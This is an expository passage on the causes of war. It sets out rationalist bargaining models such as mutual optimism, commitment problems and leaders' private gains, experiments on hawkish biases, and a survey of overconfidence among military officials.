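Estimates of resolve raise the same difficulty. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A Russian government that meant to back down might have given the same warning, so Germany could not be sure from the warning alone that Russia would fight.

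To convince others that it is willing to fight, a government has to do something that a less determined one would hesitate to copy, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation on a promise to fight. Such signals are credible because they are burdensome or dangerous, so a government may have to run a real risk of war to be believed.

Private information can also make a low offer sensible. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar analyse a game in which one state makes a single offer to a rival whose strength it does not know. Suppose Tarn makes the offer and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A strong Orla would win with probability 0.7, so it would accept any offer of at least 0.6 of the prize. A weak Orla would win with probability 0.3, so it would accept any offer of at least 0.2.

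If Tarn offers 0.6, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Orla is weak but faces a war worth 0.2 when Orla is strong. If Tarn puts the chance that Orla is strong at one in four, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.65, so Tarn makes it and accepts a one-in-four risk of war. With these figures, the low offer is better whenever the chance that Orla is strong is below two in three.

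Tarn's estimate may be perfectly calibrated. If Tarn faced many such rivals and a quarter of them were strong, it would fight a quarter of the time without ever misjudging the odds. Reliable evidence of Orla's strength would change Tarn's offer, but better reasoning would not.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

A rational leader who sees a rival preparing to fight should wonder what the rival knows. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay used this idea to prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war in a certain class of models.

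They introduce the argument with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. Thinking only of her own roll, Alice would play on a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would do the same, so if he agrees to play he has at least a 4, and her 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore play only on a 5 or 6. Bob reasons likewise, so a 5 cannot win either. If both play only on a 6, they tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays, whatever they roll.

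The general proof starts from the assumption that two states would go to war in some set of circumstances. Both can see that war is about to start, so both know they are in one of those circumstances. Each state must then expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, averaged over those circumstances. The two states' chances of victory add up to 1, and so do their shares in the settlement. Adding the two requirements together therefore gives the condition that 1 minus the combined costs of war is at least 1, which is impossible if war costs anything.

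The proof still holds for leaders with certain biases, such as those who ignore unpleasant news. But it assumes that both sides held the same beliefs before receiving any private information. If they did not, war may be possible. In these models, optimism that comes only from private information disappears once each side considers why the other is willing to fight, but optimism that leaders already had may remain.

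Slantchev and Tarar object to two other assumptions. In Fey and Ramsay's models, war happens only if both sides choose it, and either side can get a settlement on fixed terms by asking for one. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each state and the settlement gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but if the first chooses to negotiate, the second must accept 0.2. But a state cannot refuse an attack the way it can refuse a bet, so to avoid war it has to offer terms that its rival prefers to fighting.

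They also point out that bluffing works differently in a crisis than in a card game. A gambler with a good hand wants to hide it, so agreeing to play reveals something about the hand. A strong state wants its rival to see its strength and make concessions. Weak states also want to appear strong, so a rival's firmness is weak evidence of its strength.

In Slantchev and Tarar's game, war occurs only when Tarn is confident enough to make the low offer and Orla turns out to be strong. They call this mutual optimism and conclude that it can cause war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay had already criticised games of this kind. Once Orla refuses the low offer, Tarn knows that Orla is strong and would raise the offer, but the rules do not allow it.

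Slantchev and Tarar answer by adding a third type of opponent. Suppose Orla's chance of victory is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and Tarn gives these probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.2. Tarn's best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. If Orla refuses, Tarn raises its probability that Orla is the strongest type from 0.2 to 0.375. If Tarn could make a second offer, it would still do better to offer 0.4 and risk war than to offer the 0.65 that every type would accept. If Tarn could reopen talks indefinitely and Orla could not fight without Tarn's consent, Tarn would never have to concede anything.

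In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay describe their earlier models as a "thought experiment", not intended as a realistic picture of conflict. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), they dispute Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism. They argue that a state that knows the true odds, as Orla does in Slantchev and Tarar's game, cannot be optimistic about them. They also object that Slantchev and Tarar call Tarn optimistic whenever its beliefs lead it to make the risky offer, which makes the link with war true by definition. Moreover, once Tarn has decided to take the risk, the chance of war falls from two in three towards zero as Tarn grows more confident that Orla is weak, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism caused war.

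Fey and Ramsay then gave both sides private information about their strength and tried several definitions of mutual optimism. No definition made mutual optimism both necessary and sufficient for war. War could even occur between two sides that were almost entirely pessimistic, because a slightly stronger state has reason to make larger demands to distinguish itself from weaker ones.

Fey and Ramsay's *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) provides another example, in which either side can start a war. In a simplified form, each state has a one-in-three chance of being flawed, meaning it has a hidden military weakness, and is otherwise sound. A sound state beats a flawed one with probability 0.65, and states of the same type are evenly matched. Peace is worth 0.5 to each side, and war is worth a side's probability of winning minus 0.1. Against an average opponent, a sound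 state wins with probability 0.55, so war is worth only 0.45 to it and it should prefer peace.

But if each state expects a sound rival to attack anyway, its own decision matters only when the rival is flawed. War against a flawed rival is worth 0.55, so a sound state attacks. Two sound states therefore fight an even war worth 0.4 to each, although both were pessimistic. If neither expects an attack, peace is equally stable.

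Theorists do not dispute that when two sides' demands add up to more than the prize, there is no bargaining range and they cannot settle until someone's beliefs change. They disagree about whether rational leaders would still hold such beliefs when war began, and whether the beliefs or the bargaining around them should count as the cause. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) points out that most of this work takes mutually optimistic beliefs as given.

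Fearon suggests that limits on reasoning may explain more disagreements about military strength than private information does. If secrets about strength were often important, leaders would lower their estimates of their own chances when a rival refused to back down, much as Alice does when Bob agrees to play. Leaders often revise their view of a rival's resolve in a crisis, but Fearon did not know of a clear case in which they revised their view of its strength in this way. His suggestion rests on an impression from diplomatic history, and tests of how officials judge evidence bear on it more directly.

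Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances, which can make a state stronger than its opponent expects. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that mutual optimism from such secrets could plausibly trigger conflict. Even a leader who reasons well would underrate a rival whose ally is secret.

### A preventive war without error

Even complete information does not guarantee peace. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the prize in both. Orla, the declining state, would win with probability 0.9 now but only 0.2 later. A war would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.1, and both governments know all these figures.

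If Orla fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.7. If it waits, Tarn can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. By the second period Tarn will have a 0.8 chance of winning a war, so war will be worth 0.7 to Tarn, and Tarn will leave Orla no more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to Orla, so Orla attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave Orla 0.9 in each period to a war now. Orla would have 1.8 in total, and Tarn would have 0.2, twice the 0.1 it can expect from fighting now. But in the second period Tarn could get 0.7 by fighting and only 0.1 from the deal, so Orla knows that Tarn would break its promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later have reason to break it.

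Orla may go to war without thinking Tarn hostile or expecting it to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Better forecasting would not prevent such a war. If Orla's leaders wrongly believed that they would stay as strong as they are now, they would have no reason to hurry and could settle, and correcting that error would bring on the war.

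With these figures, a peaceful settlement becomes possible if the shift is small enough to leave Orla's later chance of winning above 0.6. Tarn might also avoid an attack by limiting its own growth or giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

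A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose either side would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.35 if it were attacked, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side then needs at least 0.55 from a settlement to refrain from attacking, so together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. Both would prefer an even split to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, and that the benefit of striking first more often narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

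The object of a dispute can also be a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused to cede them, largely because they feared he would use the advantage to demand more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid. Powell finds the same mechanism in all these cases, since each involves a large and rapid shift in power.

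He also gives reasons to doubt that private information explains most fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood one another's strength and resolve quite well. In the 1930s, British leaders were uncertain how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became less willing to satisfy him, and shortly before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him" if he really wanted to annex land in the east. The standard models of private information cannot explain this, because in those models a state that knows exactly what its rival will accept always prefers to concede it.

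Powell adds a reason for war that does not depend on a future shift in power. A state may have to arm indefinitely to deter an attack, and it may judge that fighting once to remove the threat would cost less.

How often commitment problems cause wars is less clear. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy argues that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves. Fearon takes a similar view of 1914. Fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would stay out.

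### Leaders who gain while others pay

So far "Orla" has stood for a government that counts the whole cost of war as its own. Fearon makes the same assumption, although he believes that leaders who profit from war while others bear the cost are very important in practice.

If the odds are even, war would cost each country 0.1, and Orla's ruler bears none of Orla's share, then the ruler demands 0.5, where the country as a whole would accept 0.4. Tarn will still give up as much as 0.6, so a settlement remains possible. But the range of acceptable settlements is half as wide, and excess optimism of just over 0.1 is enough to eliminate it, instead of just over 0.2. A smaller mistake can therefore lead to war when the ruler does not bear its costs.

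If the ruler also gains from the fighting itself, war can start without any mistake. Suppose a war would let the ruler silence opponents and stay in office, and that this is worth 0.2 of the prize. The ruler will then demand at least 0.7, which is more than Tarn will give. The ruler may know the odds exactly and care only about holding on to power. Better advice would only help such a ruler choose the right moment. Accountability could prevent the war by letting the people who suffer its losses remove or restrain the person who orders it.

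The same calculation applies to governments or movements that value fighting for its own sake, whether for glory or because they think it a duty. Fearon's puzzle does not arise for them, because it depends on war being costly. If fighting is worth more to them than the two sides' combined losses, no division of the prize will satisfy both sides. A guarantee that the other side will keep its word will not help, and neither will holding leaders accountable if their followers share the aim. Their opponents can still try to deter or disarm them, but this does not change their aim.

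A crisis may have several causes that could lead to war, and removing one may be enough to keep the peace. Better reasoning can therefore prevent some wars that also have other causes, provided that those other causes still leave a settlement both sides would accept and keep.

| Cause | What prevents a settlement | What could remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Biased belief | At least one side overrates what it would gain by fighting | Better reasoning |
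| Private information | Neither side can trust what the other claims about its strength or resolve | Credible disclosure, such as inspection or a signal too costly to fake |
| Commitment problem | One side would later have reason to break the agreement | Enforcement |
| Leaders' private gain | The people who decide on war profit from it or escape its costs | Accountability |
| Aims that prize fighting itself | One side wants the war as well as the prize | None of these |

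## Laboratory experiments on biases that favour force

Psychologists have documented many biases in how people judge and choose, mostly in experiments that had nothing to do with war. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that almost all of the recently discovered ones favour force when they affect decisions about conflict. (Kahneman was a psychologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on decisions under uncertainty, and Renshon is a political scientist.)

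Kahneman and Renshon use "hawkish" to mean inclined to suspicion and aggression during a conflict, and reluctant to trust or cooperate when someone tries to settle it. They imagine a leader who hears from two advisers, a hawk and a dove, and claim that the leader's biases will make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than a knowledgeable observer with no part in the dispute would find them. They do not claim that hawks are usually wrong, or that suspicion of a rival is always unjustified.

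### How people judge themselves and their rivals

People tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, tendencies that Kahneman and Renshon group as positive illusions. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, though only about a third of such businesses succeed. If leaders on both sides of a dispute share these illusions, their estimates may be too optimistic to leave a bargaining range. Overconfident negotiators also concede less and reach deadlock more often. One study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese than among Canadians, so the bias is not equally strong everywhere.

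The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. Edward Jones and Victor Harris demonstrated it in 1967 with short essays about Cuba that either supported or opposed Fidel Castro. They told one group of readers that the writers had chosen their side and another group that the side had been assigned, then asked both groups to estimate each writer's real opinion of Castro. An assigned essay is very poor evidence of its writer's opinion, but the second group still thought that the writers of pro-Castro essays were more favourable to him. Kahneman and Renshon describe the difference between the two groups' estimates as minor.

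Orla's leaders made much the same mistake when they neglected Tarn's fear. They thought a peaceful state would rarely arm, just as the readers in Jones and Harris's experiment seem to have thought that an opponent of Castro would rarely write in his favour, even when instructed to. Those readers at least knew about the instruction, whereas a government often has to guess what pressures its rival is under.

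The error reverses when someone we dislike behaves well. Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they tended to attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances. A hawk who reasons this way can explain anything the rival does, by treating attacks as evidence of its true nature and concessions as forced. Learning about the error does not seem to help much, because students who had studied it still made it.

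People also overestimate how easily others can see what they are thinking, a bias known as the illusion of transparency. In experiments, liars thought their lies were more obvious than they were, and negotiators thought the other side understood their preferences better than it did. A government that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will see little need to reassure anyone. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of Acheson, who was sure during the advance to the Yalu that China knew it was not in danger.

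Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In 2002 Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a real peace plan written by the Israeli government. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who knew it came from their own government. Americans sympathetic to Israel read a hypothetical plan and called it even-handed if they thought Israelis had written it, but biased in favour of the Palestinians if they thought Palestinians had. The effect also appeared among Israelis, with Jewish hawks thinking a plan was bad for Israel when told it came from Yitzhak Rabin's dovish government.

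This bias could block a settlement even when a bargaining range exists. Suppose Orla would accept any share of the port above 0.4 and Tarn offers 0.5. If Orla's leaders undervalue whatever Tarn proposes by a quarter, they see the offer as 0.375 and refuse it. They might accept the same terms from a mediator.

But who wrote a proposal is also evidence about what is in it. Peace plans are full of vague clauses, and an adversary who proposes one has probably found a reading that suits it. Alice reasoned this way in the dice game when she took Bob's willingness to bet as a reason not to bet herself. Maoz and colleagues showed that authorship changes people's opinion of a plan, but not that it changes their opinion too much. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders have a duty to be wary of an adversary's offers, and claim only that leaders will be warier than they should be.

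### Losses, concessions and false certainty

In a classroom experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues gave half the participants a coffee mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. They asked the others how much money they would find as attractive as a mug. Everyone faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash, but the owners valued the mug at $7.12 on average and the others at $3.50. This endowment effect is one result of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

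In negotiations, each side counts its own concessions as losses and the other's as gains. Suppose two equally armed states discuss scrapping weapons, and each feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. Each will want the other to scrap at least twice as many weapons as it scraps itself, so no deal can satisfy both. Territorial disputes are also hard to settle because people seem to get used to gains faster than to losses. After a conquest, the winner may soon regard the land as its own while the loser still regards it as stolen, so both would see giving it up as a loss.

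Many people who are usually cautious will gamble to escape a certain loss. Offered a choice between losing $900 for sure and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, a large majority take the gamble, although the average loss is the same. Kahneman and Renshon think this is why leaders who are losing a war fight on when they have little chance of recovering. The finding also matters for Fearon's bargaining range, which depends on leaders not preferring such gambles. The preference seems common among ordinary people when every option looks like a loss, but in real wars it is hard to separate from self-interest, since a leader who will lose office by surrendering may have little more to lose by fighting on.

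Pseudo-certainty is the habit of treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only if something else happens first. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky described a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who got past that stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Most people (74 per cent) chose the "sure" $30. The choice was equivalent to one between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, but when Kahneman and Tversky put it that way, 58 per cent preferred the $45.

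Kahneman and Renshon see the same habit in the Israeli debate over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Hawks concentrated on the fact that the Sinai would certainly help Israel in a war, but returning it might make war less likely. If Israel had a 40 per cent chance of war while it held the Sinai, and a 20 per cent chance of losing that war, its overall chance of losing a war would be 8 per cent. If returning the land doubled the chance of losing a war but cut the chance of having one to 10 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 4 per cent. Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace that followed strongly suggest the hawks were wrong, although that peace does not show that the hawks reasoned badly from what they knew in 1978.

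### Overconfidence in a wargame

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people judged mugs, essays and small bets. In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested positive illusions in a game that more closely resembled war. They recruited people from the area around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, to lead imaginary countries. Before the game, the players ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth among its military, its infrastructure and cash reserves. They were paid for taking part and expected a bonus if they won, which they could do with several different strategies.

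Players in the experiment were generally too optimistic, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. According to Kahneman and Renshon, this link was statistically significant only for men. The experiment therefore supports a claim about men better than one about people in general, though it does not establish that overconfident women behave differently.

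The researchers measured the players' confidence but did not manipulate it. A player who enjoys dominating others might both boast beforehand and attack without provocation, in which case correcting the player's overconfidence would not have prevented the attack. To apply the counterfactual test, researchers would have to lower the confidence of randomly chosen players and see whether they attacked less.

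### Whether groups correct their members

Leaders seldom decide alone, and critics of psychological explanations have argued that individual biases may disappear in a group. A committee can cancel out errors that point in different directions, but it is less likely to help when most of its members make the same mistake. If five people vote independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the biased option, the majority will choose it 84 per cent of the time.

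*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on reactive devaluation, risk-seeking in the face of losses, and the intentionality bias, which is a readiness to assume that others acted deliberately. The experiments compared individuals with groups, both with and without a hierarchy. The groups were just as biased as the individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more prone to disagreement.

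These results count against the critics on three biases, but they don't show that a government's procedures are useless. Real advisers may have days to study a question, access to intelligence, and colleagues whose job is to disagree. The experiments suggest that making a group larger or more varied is not enough to correct these biases.

Groups can introduce errors of their own. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. A higher starting estimate does not necessarily make groups more hawkish. In the earlier bargaining example, Tarn risked war because it thought a strong Orla was unlikely, and a higher estimate would have led it to make the offer that guaranteed peace. The slow revision is more worrying, because a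 rival's signals will have little effect on a group that has already formed a view.

A hawkish adviser can also influence a leader when no bias is involved. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Conflictual policies became more likely the more hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. Hawkish advice therefore matters, but counting decisions cannot show whether it matters more than it should, as Kahneman and Renshon claim.

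### Fighting without a bias

Private information can produce fights in a laboratory too. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) had paid volunteers at two Californian universities play a game that begins just after one country has threatened another. A coin toss makes the threatened country strong or weak, and only that country knows the result. It can concede or escalate. If it escalates, the country that made the threat can back down or fight, and it wins a fight only if the threatened country is weak.

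In one version, a country that concedes or backs down loses 10 points and the other side gains 10, while the loser of a fight loses 15 and the winner gains 15. A strong country should always escalate, and a weak one should sometimes bluff. If weak countries bluff one time in five, an escalating country is strong five times in six. Fighting it is then worth 15 × 1/6 − 15 × 5/6, or −10, the same as backing down. If the threatening country fights four times in five, a weak country does equally well by bluffing or conceding. If both sides play these strategies, 60 per cent of crises escalate and 48 per cent end in a fight, although nobody misjudges the odds. In the four versions that Kim and colleagues used, perfectly rational players would fight in between 22 and 56 per cent of crises, depending on the version.

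The volunteers' choices were so far from the rational prediction that a model in which weak countries and their opponents chose at random fitted the results better. Teams of five were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to how their opponents actually played, but games between teams ended no closer to the rational prediction than games between individuals.

The voting rule had a large effect. Some teams decided by majority, while others fought unless all five members voted against it. If each member independently had a 30 per cent chance of voting to fight, a majority team would fight 16 per cent of the time, and a team that needed unanimity to hold back would fight 83 per cent of the time. In the experiment, teams responding to an escalation fought significantly more often under the unanimity rule in all four games. Members of weak teams voted to bluff less often under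 the same rule, since a single vote would commit the whole team. A historian who saw only the teams' decisions might attribute them to psychology when they were partly the result of the voting rule.

In the version described above, a fight destroys nothing, because the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. No peaceful division would therefore be better for both players than fighting, so the game does not reproduce the puzzle Fearon set out to explain. Each side's strength also stays the same over time, so the experiment cannot show whether people fight because they expect a rival that grows stronger to break its promises later.

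### Imagining the rival's point of view

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports a survey experiment with members of the public in China and the United States. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation. If people misjudge a rival because they neglect its circumstances, considering its point of view ought to have helped. Respondents in both countries, especially China, also showed thinking consistent with the security dilemma.

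One reason may be that people imagine the rival's point of view using what they already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks Tarn is aggressive will imagine an aggressive Tarn in more detail. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologist Roderick Kramer, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game were more likely to become suspicious of them. Researchers have also found that such rumination makes people more confident in their mistaken judgements.

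Accurate empathy can also lead to escalation. If Orla correctly realises that Tarn is frightened enough to attack, as can happen in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, it has good reason to prepare for war. Understanding a rival's fear makes the rival seem less wicked, but the rival may be just as dangerous, so Orla would also need some way to calm Tarn down.

Perspective-taking looks more promising for treaties than for threats. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* argues that people who can see issues as other countries see them are more likely to support international agreements, because they take more considerations into account. Loyalty to a political party weakens this effect. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American competition with China, concludes that perspective-taking is necessary but has biases of its own. American observers tend to project their own outlook onto China, while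 Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. Abbe recommends imagining China's position as only one of a broad set of measures to help American analysts anticipate Chinese decisions.

### Whether the biases really lean towards force

Kahneman and Renshon call their thesis that biases favour force a "chance observation", made while drawing up a list of biases. They offer no deep reason for the pattern and do not claim that it always holds. They repeated the thesis in 2017. But they never count the known biases that discourage force, and a list that starts from a suspected pattern is likely to contain the items that fit it.

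Some of the evidence cited for biases that favour force points towards restraint. When Harvard University added new health plans, existing employees mostly kept their old ones, while new employees were more likely to choose the new plans. This preference for the status quo ought to make a leader slow to start a war. People also tend to prefer a sure gain of $850 to a 90 per cent chance of $1,000, which is worth $900 on average, so a state that is doing well may be too cautious to fight for more. Loss aversion can work in either direction. It makes concessions painful, but it also makes a leader reluctant to fight if the losses they have in mind are the lives and cities a war would put at risk.

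Optimism can also make a leader expect too much from negotiation, as Kahneman and Renshon admit. They also concede that more politicians in the 1930s should have explained Hitler's behaviour by his character instead of excusing it as a response to the Treaty of Versailles. A government that trusts a rival can make the attribution error in the rival's favour, by blaming circumstances for the rival's hostile acts.

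The thesis also conflates two effects of bias. Some biases make a leader more receptive to hawkish advice, as reactive devaluation does by discrediting a peace offer. Others raise the risk of war without favouring either hawkish or dovish advice. For example, a state that thinks its determination to fight is obvious may fail to deter an attacker because it neglects to issue a warning, which the hawk in Kahneman and Renshon's story would have recommended.

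A fairer test would take a list of biases from someone with no interest in war and ask judges who did not know the hypothesis whether each one favours force or restraint. Biases that psychologists and political scientists identified later also offer some check, though people who study bias in foreign policy are usually looking for causes of conflict. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion*, for example, reports a hawkish bias that Kahneman and Renshon did not list, in which a sense of their own state's power makes people see more threats abroad. In an American experiment, people perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was declining.

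This evidence makes a bias towards force plausible between states that are already hostile, because existing distrust strengthens both the attribution error and reactive devaluation. It gives much weaker support for a general bias towards force in human judgement.

### Whether a hawkish bias could be prudent

A tendency that produces errors may still be useful if it prevents worse ones. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. They draw on an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, the records of American officials during the Cold War, and a study of Ronald Reagan. They suggest the intuition evolved because it deterred attacks, and call it "ecologically rational", meaning well suited to the conditions in which people use it.

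Suppose, for example, that Tarn would gain 10 by raiding Orla, but that if Orla retaliated, Tarn would lose 30 and Orla 5. Once the raid is over, retaliating only adds to Orla's losses, so Tarn will raid if it expects Orla to calculate in this way. If Tarn knows that Orla's leaders lose their tempers, it will not raid, and Orla will avoid the loss of 5 because it won't have to retaliate.

A quick temper helps only if the rival knows about it and was considering an attack. It does harm when a leader mistakes an accident for a raid, and it may be disastrous when retaliation could lead to nuclear war. Leaders can get most of the benefit without the bias by publicly committing to retaliate against a clear attack while judging ambiguous acts accurately.

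In Kramer's experiment, subjects became more suspicious when they had longer to think, which is some evidence against the idea that careful thought favours cooperation. But they were brooding on other people's motives rather than working through the likely results of a policy, so what leaders think about may matter more than how long they think.

### What small stakes and ordinary subjects cannot show

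The volunteers in Kim and colleagues' experiment earned about $32 each. Nobody's life or office was at risk, and nobody had to deal with the same opponent for the next ten years. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or might make them less careful by adding fear and exhaustion, and we cannot learn which from experiments with small payments.

In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated and extended several survey experiments to see how much the presentation of a scenario affects the results. Telling people that the situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference, but adding detail about the context weakened the effects. A real crisis involves far more detail than any questionnaire, so a bias that looks strong in a short scenario may be weaker in a cabinet meeting.

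Experience does not always remove a bias. People who had traded sports memorabilia for years were less prone to the endowment effect than novices, but professional financial analysts were just as overconfident as students when making predictions in their own field. Traders find out quickly and often whether they made a good deal, whereas leaders have few chances to learn from repeated wars. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the difference between the two groups, though his comparison does not show how officials perform on the judgements that lead to war.

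Even a bias that officials do share might seldom change their decisions. If reactive devaluation makes every offer from Tarn seem a quarter less valuable to Orla, and Orla needs at least 0.4 of the port, the bias changes Orla's answer only for offers between 0.4 and about 0.53. The experiments measure the size of the discount, but not how often real offers fall within that range.

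## How well officials judge uncertain facts and forecasts

Most experiments on judgment use ordinary people, but Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked nearly 2,000 military officers and civilian officials how likely various statements were to be true. They were far too sure of their answers. Researchers who checked the forecasts in real intelligence reports got conflicting results, and in the largest set of forecasts the analysts were too cautious.

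### Scoring a probability

An official is well calibrated if the statements they call 90 per cent likely are true about 90 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures the error in each answer as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Someone who gives a statement a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it is true and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it is false. In Friedman's survey, the statements that officials rated at 90 per cent were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average score on those answers was therefore

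0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354.

If the officials had said 50 per cent every time, they would have scored 0.25 whether the statements were true or not. The best single figure, 57 per cent, would have scored 0.245. The officials judged these statements hardly better than chance, and their overconfidence made their scores much worse.

A good forecaster must be well calibrated and must also discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the statements that turn out to be true. If half of all statements are true, someone who answers 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but gives a leader no idea which statements are more likely to be true. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

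### Overconfidence among officials

Friedman worked with the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the US National War College and a Norwegian intelligence school. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements. Nearly three-quarters of the officials were serving in the military. In most classes more than 90 per cent of the students took part, so the results don't depend on a few unusual volunteers.

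Each official judged 30 to 40 statements. Most were about facts that Friedman could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent throughout. Sixteen per cent could have expected a better score from picking probabilities at random. The officials did have some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they chose figures so close to 0 or 100 that their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would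 have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

All nineteen classes were overconfident. Men and women performed about equally, as did soldiers and civilians. Friedman also considered whether officials had struggled with percentages because they normally express uncertainty in words. Some of them answered with standard phrases from American intelligence reports instead, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgements about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

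People tend to be overconfident about hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, about easy ones. We do not know whether the survey was as hard as the questions officials face at work, so we can't assume that a general who is 90 per cent sure of a judgement at work is right 57 per cent of the time. Comparing groups on the same questions is more reliable. When 775 members of the public took a survey that one War College class had taken, they were about as overconfident as the officials, so expertise and professional incentives had not noticeably improved the officials' calibration.

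### Two experiments within the survey

Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read an explanation before they began. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the errors, and learned that almost everyone would have done better with less certainty. This took two minutes on average. These officials scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not read the explanation. Lower scores are better, so this was an improvement of about 6 per cent.

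Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement. The average answer moved from 28 to 23 percentage points away from 50. The officials had learned nothing new about the world, and their average score was still worse than 0.25. The experiment shows that a warning can quickly reduce overconfidence but leaves most of it in place.

In the other experiment, Friedman asked opposite versions of the same question. For example, half the officials estimated the chance that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent, and they exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of them.

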